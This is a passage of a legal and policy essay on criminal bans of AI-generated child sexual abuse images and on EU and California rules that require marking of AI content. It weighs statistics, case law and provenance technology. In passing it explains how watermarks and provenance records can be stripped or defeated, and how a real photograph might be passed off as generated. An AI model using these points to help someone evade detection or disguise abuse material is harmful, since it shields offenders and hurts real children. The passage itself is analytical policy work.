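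For years juries also had little trouble deciding whether an image showed a real child. In *United States v. Kimler* (2003), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors do not always need an expert to establish that a child is real, because jurors can still tell real images from virtual ones by looking. That assumption was reasonable in 2003 but is much less safe now, and if a court abandoned it, the government's complaint about proof would be considerably stronger.

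The objection to a flat ban is therefore one of principle, at least when the image is acknowledged to be synthetic. The constitutionality of a milder measure, such as asking the accused for evidence, depends much more on how often prosecutions fail.

### Shifting the burden of proof

Congress has already written a law of this milder kind. Besides creating the obscenity offence, the PROTECT Act redefined child pornography to include computer images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, and it excluded drawings and cartoons, much as O'Connor had suggested. It also gave the accused an affirmative defence if they can prove that no actual minor took part in making the image. The defence covers possession as well as distribution, which closes the gaps Kennedy identified in the 1996 version, but it does not cover morphed images of identifiable children. The Supreme Court has never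 decided whether this arrangement is constitutional.

Under it, Anderegg would have had a complete defence to a possession charge, since everyone agrees that his images show no real person. The owner of a real photograph could no longer escape conviction merely by suggesting that a computer might have made it. This fits the purpose of protecting proof much better than the obscenity offence does.

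This method would work best for people who make images themselves. Someone who uses Stable Diffusion can save the text prompt, the model, the settings and the seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. An examiner who runs the program again with these should get the same picture or one extremely close to it. An offender could try to abuse the method by feeding a real photograph into the program and saving the settings, so the examiner would have to check that the program can produce the picture without the photograph.

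People who did not make the image are in a worse position, for the reason Kennedy gave. A man who downloaded a synthetic picture from a stranger does not have the seed or prompt used to generate it, and if experts cannot tell whether the child is real, neither can he. Under the 2003 defence, he could go to prison as if he had a photograph of real abuse.

Congress could reduce that risk by requiring defendants to produce only some evidence that the image is synthetic, such as the site it came from or an examiner's opinion. Prosecutors would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the child is real. A bare claim that the picture could be AI-generated would still fail, but defendants would no longer be convicted when the evidence is evenly balanced. More guilty people would escape conviction than under the present defence. Some people spared by the change would still face punishment,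 because anyone who downloads an obscene synthetic image can be convicted of receiving it.

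## Whether synthetic abuse images hide real victims

In *Anderegg*, the Seventh Circuit rejected the government's argument about enforcement without deciding whether synthetic images really do hinder police and prosecutors.

The argument combines three separate claims about how synthetic images might obstruct enforcement:

- Investigators spend time searching for children who do not exist.
- Defendants claim that real images are artificial.
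- Offenders alter real images so that they look artificial, or so that clues to the child's identity disappear.

There is good evidence from 2025 and 2026 that AI-made abuse images are spreading and that many of them harm real children. The evidence that they hide other crimes is much weaker.

### What the American figures count

US companies must report any CSAM they find to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and 1.5 million of them had some connection to generative AI, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The AI-related figure for 2024 was 67,000. The breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* shows that most of the AI-related reports in 2025 concerned something other than synthetic images.

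| AI-related reports in 2025 | What they record |
|---|---|
| 1.1 million | Amazon's scans of AI training data |
| More than 200,000 | Some link to AI, with too little detail to tell what it was |
| 145,000 | Users putting an existing abuse file through an AI tool without a text prompt |
| 30,000 | Users trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and a text prompt |
| 12,000 | Abuse images that companies found in training data (excluding Amazon's bulk reports) |
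| 7,000 | Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images |
| 3,000 | Other uses, such as exploitation through chat |

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how Amazon's reports misled the public about the amount of AI-generated abuse material. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, but in January 2026 Bloomberg revealed that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had been checking its training data against a database of known abuse images, and had set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, so many of the files may not have been CSAM. Before Bloomberg's story, a press release for a Senate bill had cited the *Times* article as evidence that AI-generated material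 was proliferating.

Amazon told Engadget that it takes a "deliberately cautious approach" to scanning (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). That is sensible for keeping abuse images out of a model, but it gave investigators nothing they could use. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said the reports contained "very little to almost no information" (The Star, *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, 2026). NCMEC now leaves Amazon's bulk reports out of its headline figure, which has fallen to "more than 400,000".

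Even the lower figure counts reports, not pictures or victims. The largest category with a known cause is the 145,000 uploads of existing abuse files, many of which presumably show real children. Only the 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made images clearly describe what the bans target, though some of the unexplained reports probably do too.

The statistics also miss some synthetic images. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in the files flagged only about 11,000. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a study based on 52 interviews, found that mainstream platforms don't systematically check whether the CSAM they report is AI-made and leave that to NCMEC and the police.

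### Searches for children who do not exist

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has better figures on how common synthetic images are, because its analysts examine the images themselves. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). The number of AI-generated videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. In the first half of 2026 the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

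These figures are probably too low. According to *'Infinite violations'* (Desmarais, 2026), analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is artificial, or if its creator left information about how they made it. They may therefore count a flawless synthetic picture from an unknown creator as a photograph. The IWF says its analysts often recognise a fake only because they know the victim it depicts. Such a fake harms a real child, but it is less likely to make anyone search for a child who doesn't exist.

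Investigators say that synthetic images slow them down. McNulty told NBC News that images nearly indistinguishable from real ones make it "extremely difficult" to identify victims. Rackham (2025), in *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*, reports that Greater Manchester Police feared its investigators could become overwhelmed, but also called AI cases "still the outlier". *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a review by Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), concludes that checking whether images are real delays help for children and diverts forensic staff. The review relies on earlier reports by child protection groups and researchers, and does not measure the hours lost. No police force or reporting centre appears to have published such a measurement.

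Stanford researchers predicted in 2024 that highly realistic AI images would almost certainly flood the CyberTipline "in the years to come", according to NCJA's *Tip line overwhelmed by AI-generated child abuse material*. The platform staff Stanford interviewed for its later study still thought such images were rare on their services. The prediction may yet come true, and police would then have to do far more work to find images of real children. For example, if police needed 20 hours to investigate each set of unfamiliar images, they would spend about 20.2 hours for each set that shows a real child when one set in a hundred is synthetic, and 40 hours when half are.

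However, time spent on an AI-made image can still lead investigators to a real child. NCMEC says that investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and that the offenders often had direct access to the child. In the Manchester case that Rackham describes, Hugh Nelson used 3D modelling software with an AI face-transformation feature to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images. His customers were mostly the children's fathers, uncles, family friends or neighbours. The pictures looked like cartoons, but investigators used his chat messages to trace real children who might be in danger.

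A ban on synthetic images does not help anyone tell them from photographs. It saves investigators time only if it stops people making or sharing the images, and people who run an image generator on their own computer are hard to catch. More consistent labelling by companies would help more directly, at least when a company's own AI tool made the picture. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that platforms have reason to be cautious, because wrongly labelling a photograph as AI-made could delay help for a child in danger.

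### Claims that a real image is artificial

IWF uses the term "deepfake defence" for an offender's claim that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-generated. British law enforcement is beginning to encounter this defence, according to YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a summary for youth justice lawyers of IWF's research. American prosecutors faced an earlier version after the Supreme Court's 2002 ruling in *Free Speech Coalition*. *Defeating the Virtual Defense in Child Pornography Cases*, Kreston's chapter for prosecutors, explains that they had to prove both that the child was real and that the defendant knew it.

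No publicly reported prosecution appears to have failed because a real image might have been artificial. Recent American cases suggest that prosecutors can still prove that the children in abuse images are real. In February 2026 a Connecticut appeals court rejected a man's argument that the state had not proved this about his images, according to Daley (2026), in *Court Upholds Child Porn Conviction, Says Kids Were Real*. He had admitted to a detective that he had child pornography, so the case was not a hard test. In June a jury convicted a Missouri man, Jeremy Koppenhaver, who had both photographs of real children and AI images on his laptop. Forensic examiners had separated the two, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* (2026).

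In 2024 Erik Nasarenko, a Californian prosecutor, reported eight cases that his office could not prosecute, according to ABC News' *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading*. The cases involved AI-generated content, and state law then required proof that the images showed a real child. They are therefore evidence of a gap in the law and do not show that real photographs passed as fakes.

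The absence of failed cases is only moderate evidence that the defence doesn't work. Prosecutors may quietly drop weak charges, and juries don't give reasons when they acquit. The defence may also become more effective as image generators improve. British police got mixed results when they tested AI detection tools on finished cases, according to Rackham.

A ban also does little about the most serious version of the claim, in which a man on trial for raping a child says that the video of the rape is artificial. A law against synthetic images lets prosecutors convict him of making or possessing the video, but they still have to prove the rape. Britain has banned realistic synthetic images for three decades, so defendants charged with possession there gain little by saying an image is artificial, but the claim can still create doubt about the abuse itself. Better evidence of where a recording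 came from would help in both kinds of trial.

### Real images made to look artificial

AI editing can remove details that investigators use to identify a child or a location. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also warn that mixing real and synthetic material can obscure where an image came from. If investigators then dismiss the image as artificial, they may never look for the child.

No published figure from 2025 or 2026 counts images that someone altered to hide a victim. NCMEC's 145,000 reports of users putting abuse files through AI tools show that offenders can alter images, but not that they did so to hide victims. NCMEC mainly describes such editing as a way to make new abuse images of known victims. Any count would also miss images that were successfully disguised.

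Of the three problems, disguising a real image is the most like filing the serial number off a gun, because the offender removes evidence of a particular crime. It also provides the best enforcement argument for a broad ban. Where people may lawfully keep synthetic images at home, an offender who makes a real photograph look synthetic both hides the victim and gains a legal excuse. Punishing possession of both kinds of image removes the excuse but doesn't reveal the victim.

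Legislatures can also punish people for disguising real abuse images. A picture of a real child's abuse is still CSAM after someone edits it, and the law could impose a heavier penalty on anyone who edits it to hide the child or the abuser. Such a rule would require a purpose to conceal and would not apply to people whose images never showed a real child.

### Harms that do not depend on concealment

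The simpler objection to most synthetic abuse images that come to public attention is that they harm real children. "Nudify" apps turn ordinary photographs of children into sexual ones. Users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced about 23,000 sexualised images depicting children in eleven days around the start of 2026, according to an estimate in *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, an article from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. The children in such pictures suffer humiliation and anxiety whether or not the images make it harder for police to tell real abuse from synthetic.

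Offenders also use fabricated images to threaten children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of reports of financial sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual pictures unless the victim pays. Of the reports where the tactics were clear, 11% involved fabricated sexual images of the child. Other offenders use synthetic images to groom children by making abuse seem normal.

Training can cause harm too, since some image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, were trained partly on real abuse images. After Risto Bergman, a Scottish telecoms worker, pleaded guilty to making AI abuse images, the prosecutor, David Bernard, said that "real-life child victims" were behind every such picture, according to Sky News' *Risto Bergman* (2025). That goes too far, since a model can make such images by combining what it learned from innocent pictures of children and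 from adult pornography. But the user of a downloaded model will seldom know what it was trained on.

It is harder to establish whether viewing synthetic images leads people to abuse children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research in which people who used CSAM more often were more likely to seek contact with children, but that does not show which caused the other. Some philosophers have suggested that images made without children could instead prevent abuse by giving people an outlet. Ó Ciardha and colleagues find this implausible for the material now in circulation, but leave room for research on carefully controlled alternatives.

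Direct harm therefore justifies banning most of these images, but it is a weak reason to punish someone who privately makes a picture of no real person with a model that was not trained on abuse material. If the model was trained on such material, it is debatable whether each new picture adds to the victims' injury. Banning these private pictures as well has to be justified by the risk that they will spread or encourage abuse, or by their effect on enforcement.

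### British and EU law

In 1994 the British Parliament extended its ban on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the child in the image exists. Possession carries up to five years in prison, the same as for a real photograph. Sexual images of children that do not look like photographs, such as cartoons, generally fall under a separate offence of possessing "prohibited images", which carries up to three years.

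This distinction suits the enforcement argument, but British law also considers direct harm. Nelson's pictures did not look like photographs, so police expected to treat them as prohibited images. According to Rackham, police instead used a provision covering images "derived from" a photograph to classify 1,807 of the images Nelson had made as indecent photographs. Another 1,391 remained prohibited images because police could not trace them to a source photograph.

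Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 also made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce CSAM. The offence was due to take effect on 29 June, according to YJLC. When the government announced it in February 2025, ministers emphasised direct harm, saying that offenders used such tools to alter pictures of real children and to blackmail them. The offence does not cover ordinary image generators that someone might misuse.

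In the EU, a 2011 directive already treats realistic sexual images of non-existent children as child pornography, but member states may exempt people who make and keep such images only for themselves, if they used no real abuse material and there is no risk of the images spreading. *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that legislators were negotiating new criminal rules in March 2026 and that the IWF urged them to ban AI-generated CSAM "in all forms". Desmarais reports that this ban would also cover images people make for themselves and never share.

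A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated CSAM, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban is part of the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them, so it doesn't make possessing a picture a crime. The main reason for the ban seems to be direct harm, since nudification injures the person in the picture even when everyone knows the image is fake.

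Some officials do rely on enforcement arguments. In a Tasmanian case, Justice Michael Brett said the difficulty of determining whether real children were involved and the unlimited capacity to generate such material created "a special need for general deterrence", according to Pulse Tasmania's *Tasmanian court warns AI-generated child abuse material creates special need*. He added that material without real children still caused significant harm. American prosecutors rely more on enforcement arguments because the First Amendment limits punishment for private possession when no real child is involved.

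### Six questions about synthetic images

The primary wrong, child abuse, is as grave as any in criminal law. If a ban on synthetic images reliably led police to more abused children, that benefit could justify a considerable burden on people whose images depict no real child.

The bans apply whether or not the person meant to hide a crime. British law allows a defence for people who had a legitimate reason to possess an image, or who received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. But someone who knowingly makes a synthetic image for private use is guilty even if the image never misleads an investigator.

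Few people have a good reason to want such images, so the bans discourage little valuable conduct. The main exception is safety testing, because companies need to test whether their models will produce CSAM, and any CSAM a test produces is illegal. Stanford's interviews showed that legal risk was holding back this work in the United States. Children can also break the law without realising it, for example by using a nudify app on a classmate's photograph. That causes direct harm, but YJLC thinks it will often be right to keep the child out of court.

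The weakest argument for the bans is that they protect investigators' ability to find real victims. Investigators' complaints are credible, but nobody has published how many hours they lose to synthetic images or how many real photographs are disguised as synthetic, or documented a prosecution that failed because of the deepfake defence. Stronger evidence may appear as synthetic images become more realistic and more common.

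People who possess only synthetic images face the most severe consequences, prison and lasting stigma. Companies must pay to keep their tools from producing the images. Real victims may also be harmed if police spend time pursuing people with private synthetic collections instead of looking for abused children.

Legislatures could address each problem more directly with narrower rules against distribution, images of identifiable children and disguising real photographs. They could also protect authorised safety testing, as NAAG suggests, following the US Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith computer security research. To save investigators' time, companies could report what AI did in each case. NCMEC's form has had a single "Generative AI" checkbox for everything from a new synthetic picture to an old photograph in a training set. Childlight, a child safety research institute,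 recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children and mixtures of the two, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had begun a multi-year overhaul to allow more detailed reports, but that the reports' quality would still depend on what companies chose to include.

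## Laws requiring AI content to carry a record of its origin

The European Union and California require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, so that other people can find out that a machine made it. A legislature can ban synthetic abuse images, which hardly anyone has a good reason to make, but it cannot sensibly ban AI-generated pictures, video and sound in general, because most are lawful and many are useful.

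These laws are obstruction-based rules of the type that creates a trace. The primary wrongs include fraud, extortion, impersonation and lies about elections. But the laws also have an aim unrelated to crime, because many people want to know whether they are looking at a photograph. A mark could still serve that aim even if every fraudster avoided it.

### Visible labels

A visible label is a notice that people can read without software, such as an "AI-generated" caption or a logo in the corner of a video. It shows that whoever added it believed, or was willing to declare, that AI played a part. The caption is lost when someone downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere, and cropping the frame removes the logo.

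Platforms also make many labelling mistakes. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on large platforms that had promised to label such material, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta had put a "Made with AI" label on real photographs after light retouching, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

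### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal embedded in content that shows, usually to software, that an AI system made it. In a picture, the system slightly changes the colours of many pixels in a pattern too faint to see, and a matching detector checks for that pattern. Because the signal is spread across the picture, it can survive a screenshot or moderate cropping, either of which would remove a caption.

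A text watermark influences the choice of words. In one simple method, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model chooses more often from the favoured half. A person who doesn't know the rule will choose favoured words about 50% of the time. Suppose the model chooses them 70% of the time. In a passage of 200 words, a detector would then find about 140 favoured words, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million passages. In a passage of 20 words, it would find about 14, which would happen by chance about once in 17. A watermark in a short message is therefore nearly useless as evidence, and paraphrasing a long passage replaces many of the words that carry the signal.

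A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's system produced or altered the content. It doesn't show who used the system or whether they meant to deceive anyone. It also doesn't show that the scene is invented, because a genuine photograph can get an AI watermark when someone uses an AI editor to change a patch of sky.

Published error rates mostly come from laboratory tests and depend heavily on what was done to the image beforehand. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a program that attacks image watermarks without knowing how they work. After the attack, even the most resistant watermark they tested was detected only 43% of the time. There are fewer independent figures for the effects of ordinary resizing, reposting and compression than for deliberate removal of this kind. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content lets companies rely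 on their own documented tests until recognised benchmarks exist.

### Signed provenance data

Provenance data is information attached to or embedded in a file that records where it came from and how it was changed. The best-known format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When an AI system makes a picture, it writes a record that names the tool and includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the picture. The company signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature. If someone alters the picture without recording the change, the hashes no longer match. Editing programs that support the format can add a new signed record for each edit, building a history of the picture's changes.

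A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key vouched for the record and that the picture has not changed since, but not that the record is true. In 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera could be made to sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. Even with a secure camera, someone can photograph a screen showing an AI picture and get a valid signature.

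The greater weakness is that the record is easily lost. Programs that do not support the format may strip the record or fail to update it, and messaping apps and social networks often discard it when they compress an upload, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50* (2026). Law firms can also lose it when they convert evidence into a format that is easier to review. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it did so in the description. A watermark can partly repair the loss by pointing to a copy of the record stored elsewhere.

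The important measure for C2PA is how often the record survives until someone can check it, which depends on the route a file takes. A general error rate would mean little because the signature check itself makes very few errors.

### The European duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them in their professional activities. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and make them detectable as artificial. Their methods must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest, though evidently artistic or satirical works need only a more limited disclosure. Someone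 who posts a deepfake in a purely personal capacity is not a deployer, so the labelling duty does not cover many of the people likely to deceive others.

The marking duty does not cover ordinary editing assistance that leaves the user's material substantially unchanged. According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission's guidelines also exclude source code, single words and messages between machines, partly because these outputs carry no risk of deceiving people.

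The duties began on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, a deadline that has now passed, to comply with Article 50(2). Faegre Drinker (2026) put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to medium-sized firms that have outgrown the definition of a small business.

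*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the Act. It states that in most cases no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements. Companies that sign the code must therefore use at least two techniques, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, for most images, audio and video. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Very short text doesn't need a watermark, and the limit is 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

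Signatories must also offer a free detector and test whether their marks survive screenshots, cropping, translation, and printing and scanning. A company that closes without replacing its detector must give the detector to the authorities so they can still check old content. This precaution is sensible because many firms in the industry will fail.

A detector normally recognises only its own company's marks, so someone who receives a suspicious picture may not know which detector to try. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt a solution, such as a shared detector or a public signal in the file that identifies the right detector. Until then, negative results from three detectors show only that the picture carries no mark those three can read.

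By the end of July, about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed some part of the code, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission describes signing as a legally certain way to demonstrate compliance. This description is somewhat generous because, according to the 2026 amendment, such codes do not create a presumption that a signatory has obeyed the Act.

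### California's duties

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 also took effect for AI providers on 2 August 2026. It then covered companies whose publicly available systems had more than a million monthly users. They had to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer a free detection tool, and let users add a visible label, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* sets out.

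Eight weeks later the legislature rewrote these duties in a bill that took effect at once. The new version covers anyone who produces a generative AI system open to the public in California, regardless of how many users it has, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Providers no longer have to offer the visible label. The hidden disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as technically feasible, according to the bill's text on CalMatters (2026). Cropping, resizing and adjusting colours do not trigger the duty, and systems designed mainly to assist disabled people are exempt until 2029.

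When the duties began, the penalty was $5,000 per violation, and TechInformed notes that each day counted as a separate violation. A provider that left out the disclosure for 30 days could therefore owe at least $150,000. Only public officials can sue for the penalty.

The two regimes overlap, but each goes further than the other in some respects.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Content providers must mark | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video |
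| What the mark must convey | That AI generated or altered the content | The same, plus the provider, system, time and a unique identifier |
| Visible label | Required of deployers for deepfakes and some text | No longer part of providers' duties |
| Free detector | Required | Required, but a provider may direct users to someone else's |

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The COPIED Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, would direct the federal standards agency to develop provenance standards and require some AI companies to let their users attach provenance data. This requirement is closer to California's abandoned option of a visible label than to a duty to mark all AI content.

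### What a missing mark tells an investigator

Invented numbers can illustrate how much these duties might help to find deception. Suppose that of 1,000 images, 600 are genuine and 400 are AI-made, with 20 of the AI images made by deceivers and 380 by ordinary users. The mark is present on 90% of the ordinary users' images but on only 2 of the deceivers' 20, because most deceivers remove the mark or choose a system that never adds one.

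| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine images | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| AI images from ordinary users | 342 | 38 | 380 |
| AI images from deceivers | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 344 | 656 | 1,000 |

Of the 656 unmarked images, 18 (2.7%) are deceptive, compared with 2% of all 1,000 images. An investigator who finds that an image has no mark therefore learns almost nothing about whether someone is trying to deceive people with it. Even if ordinary users kept the mark on all their images, the deceptive share of unmarked images would rise only to 2.9%.

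The marks do identify 344 images as AI-made, which informs curious viewers and exposes two careless deceivers. Carelessness may be more common than the example assumes. People who pass on a fake in the heat of an argument often do not bother to remove the mark, and if deceivers left it on half of their images, it would expose 10 of the 20. The case for the mandate as a way to detect wrongdoing therefore depends on how many deceivers leave the mark in place, and no reliable estimate of that exists.

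People who want to deceive can also avoid the mark by choosing a system that never adds one. ComplexDiscovery reports that on the day the duties began, the news site Tech Times could find neither C2PA data nor a watermark in pictures from Midjourney, a popular image generator. This does not prove a violation, because the pictures may carry a private mark that a reporter cannot read. People can also run freely available models on their own computers and delete the code that adds the watermark. From January 2027, California will forbid websites from knowingly offering downloads of generators that omit the required disclosure, but copies that people already have will keep working.

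### Compelled speech

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. The Supreme Court made an exception for businesses in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), allowing states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The Court read the exception narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it ruled against a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion tell patients about the state's free or low-cost abortions.

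California has a good argument that its marking duty fits the exception. Whether a program made a picture is a matter of fact, the duty falls on the company that sells the program, and a hidden mark changes nothing that viewers see. Opponents can answer that a user's picture is not an advertisement. If a court agreed and applied intermediate scrutiny, the state would have to show that marking advances its aim, and the example of the 656 unmarked images would seriously weaken its case. Its lawyers would do better to argue that marking informs the public than that it helps catch deceivers.

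A law that makes speakers label their own work is harder to defend. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election videos. The law allowed labeled parody, but the required label would have filled the screen in the video of the satirist who sued. Article 50 treats satire more leniently, which would avoid the worst of that problem, but an American court might still object to its labels.

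### Anonymity and dissidents

A mark that records only that AI made a picture doesn't identify the user, but a unique identifier could. Suppose a student uses an AI system to draw her country's president as a pig and posts the picture anonymously. If the AI company has kept a record linking the picture's identifier to her account, the police can demand her name. Neither law requires the company to keep such a record, but many companies record their customers' activity for other reasons. Many colour laser printers already add a similar identifier to each page, using tiny yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing.

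American law protects anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, which the state had defended partly as a way to identify people who spread lies. California's law differs from Ohio's because it requires the name of the AI system rather than the author.

California law bars the free verification tool from revealing personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed. Providers also may not demand more personal information than they need as a condition of using the tool or the AI system. The code by Bontcheva and colleagues goes further on records. It makes logging what a system produces optional, and companies that do so must limit the logs to outputs and let users control how long the data is kept. Recording the system's name is also optional. These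 safeguards depend on honest companies and effective courts, so they offer little protection to a dissident whose government controls the company.

An accurate mark can also harm people. Film-makers have used AI to replace the faces of witnesses who would be in danger if recognised. Replacing a face is not one of the minor changes that California exempts, so a system covered by the Act would mark the footage as altered by AI. A government that the witness accuses could then use the mark to dismiss the whole recording. The mark would be more useful to the witness if it showed which part of the picture the system had changed. The EU code encourages companies to record the type of edit but does not require it.

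### Burdens on small developers

Large companies already used watermarks before the laws took effect, so their extra cost is modest. A student who puts an experimental image generator online has to add a hidden disclosure that is extraordinarily difficult to remove and arrange a free verification tool that other programs can use. California used to exempt services like hers with fewer than a million users. The legislature had a reason to end that exemption, since it let through many deceivers, who could get unmarked pictures by choosing a small service. But the legislature removed the threshold entirely instead of lowering it.

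Sharing tools reduces the cost of marking and detecting AI content. Both regimes let a developer rely on somebody else's detector, and the EU code allows providers with fewer than a million monthly users to charge people who make very heavy use of a costly one. Under the code, developers of free and open-source systems need only warn users in the documentation against removing the metadata. They don't have to forbid removal in the licence. Google has been working with companies including Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI on its SynthID watermark, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). Sharing tools could, however, leave small developers dependent on a competitor's technology.

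Even Meta, which can easily afford to comply, has complained about the accumulating rules, warning that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people" and add complexity for companies (PPC Land, 2026). Meta has an interest in fewer duties, but its concern about viewers is reasonable, since someone who sees a notice on every retouched holiday picture will probably stop reading the notices.

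### False trust in unmarked content

Marking some content may lead people to trust unmarked content too much. In a 2020 study, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed Americans a mixture of true and false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, participants were more likely to believe the false headlines without them, which the researchers called the implied truth effect. The warnings were about accuracy, not AI, but viewers might similarly infer that unmarked pictures are genuine. If so, they would be more likely to trust the 18 of 20 deceptive images in the worked example that carry no mark.

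Defenders of marking can reply that this is a problem of presentation. A detector could report "no mark found; this does not mean the picture is genuine", and schools could teach people what a missing mark means. The code tells companies to present results clearly and encourages them to test whether ordinary people understand them. That will help people who use a detector, but not the much larger number who scroll past a picture, see no label and draw their own conclusion.

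### The liar's dividend

People can also benefit from fakes by claiming that an authentic recording is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend" and argued that it grows as the public learns how convincing fakes can be. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested that recordings of Elon Musk praising the company's self-driving technology might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument, saying it would let famous people avoid responsibility for what they said in public.

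The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the effect in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. When participants read about the scandal, the false denial increased support for the politician and worked better than apologising or staying silent. When they watched a video of the politician's words, the denial had little effect.

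The result for video is reassuring but may be out of date. The researchers ran their experiments between 2020 and 2022, when most people had never seen a convincing AI video of a politician. People who have seen hundreds may treat video much as the participants treated text. In American courts, at least, the tactic was still rare when the Federal Judicial Center surveyed judges. ComplexDiscovery reports that only 15 of the 931 judges who responded had encountered a claim that audio or video evidence was a deepfake.

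Marking AI content does little to stop this kind of liar. An authentic video has no AI mark, but neither do most deceptive fakes, so the politician can claim that an enemy made the video with a system that doesn't add marks. The law might even make the false denial slightly more believable, since anyone can run the authentic video through an AI editor and circulate the marked copy.

### Marks on genuine recordings

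Marking genuine recordings is a more promising answer to the liar's dividend. From January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in California must have the devices embed a hidden disclosure in recordings by default, though users can turn it off. A journalist could then show which model of camera recorded a disputed video and when, and that nobody had altered it since.

Marks of this kind would also make the absence of a mark more informative. If 90% of the 600 genuine images in the worked example carried a camera's signature, 60 genuine images would be unmarked, along with the same 38 from ordinary AI users and 18 from deceivers. Deceivers' share of unmarked images would rise from 2.7% to 15.5%. If only 10% of genuine images carried a signature, which is closer to what the next few years will bring, the share would be 3%.

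Even at 15.5%, about five in six unmarked images come from innocent people. This group disproportionately includes people with old phones, people whose messaging app discarded the data, and witnesses who removed it to protect themselves. As signatures become normal, viewers may disbelieve recordings that lack one, which would give liars a new excuse to reject the recordings that are most dangerous to make.

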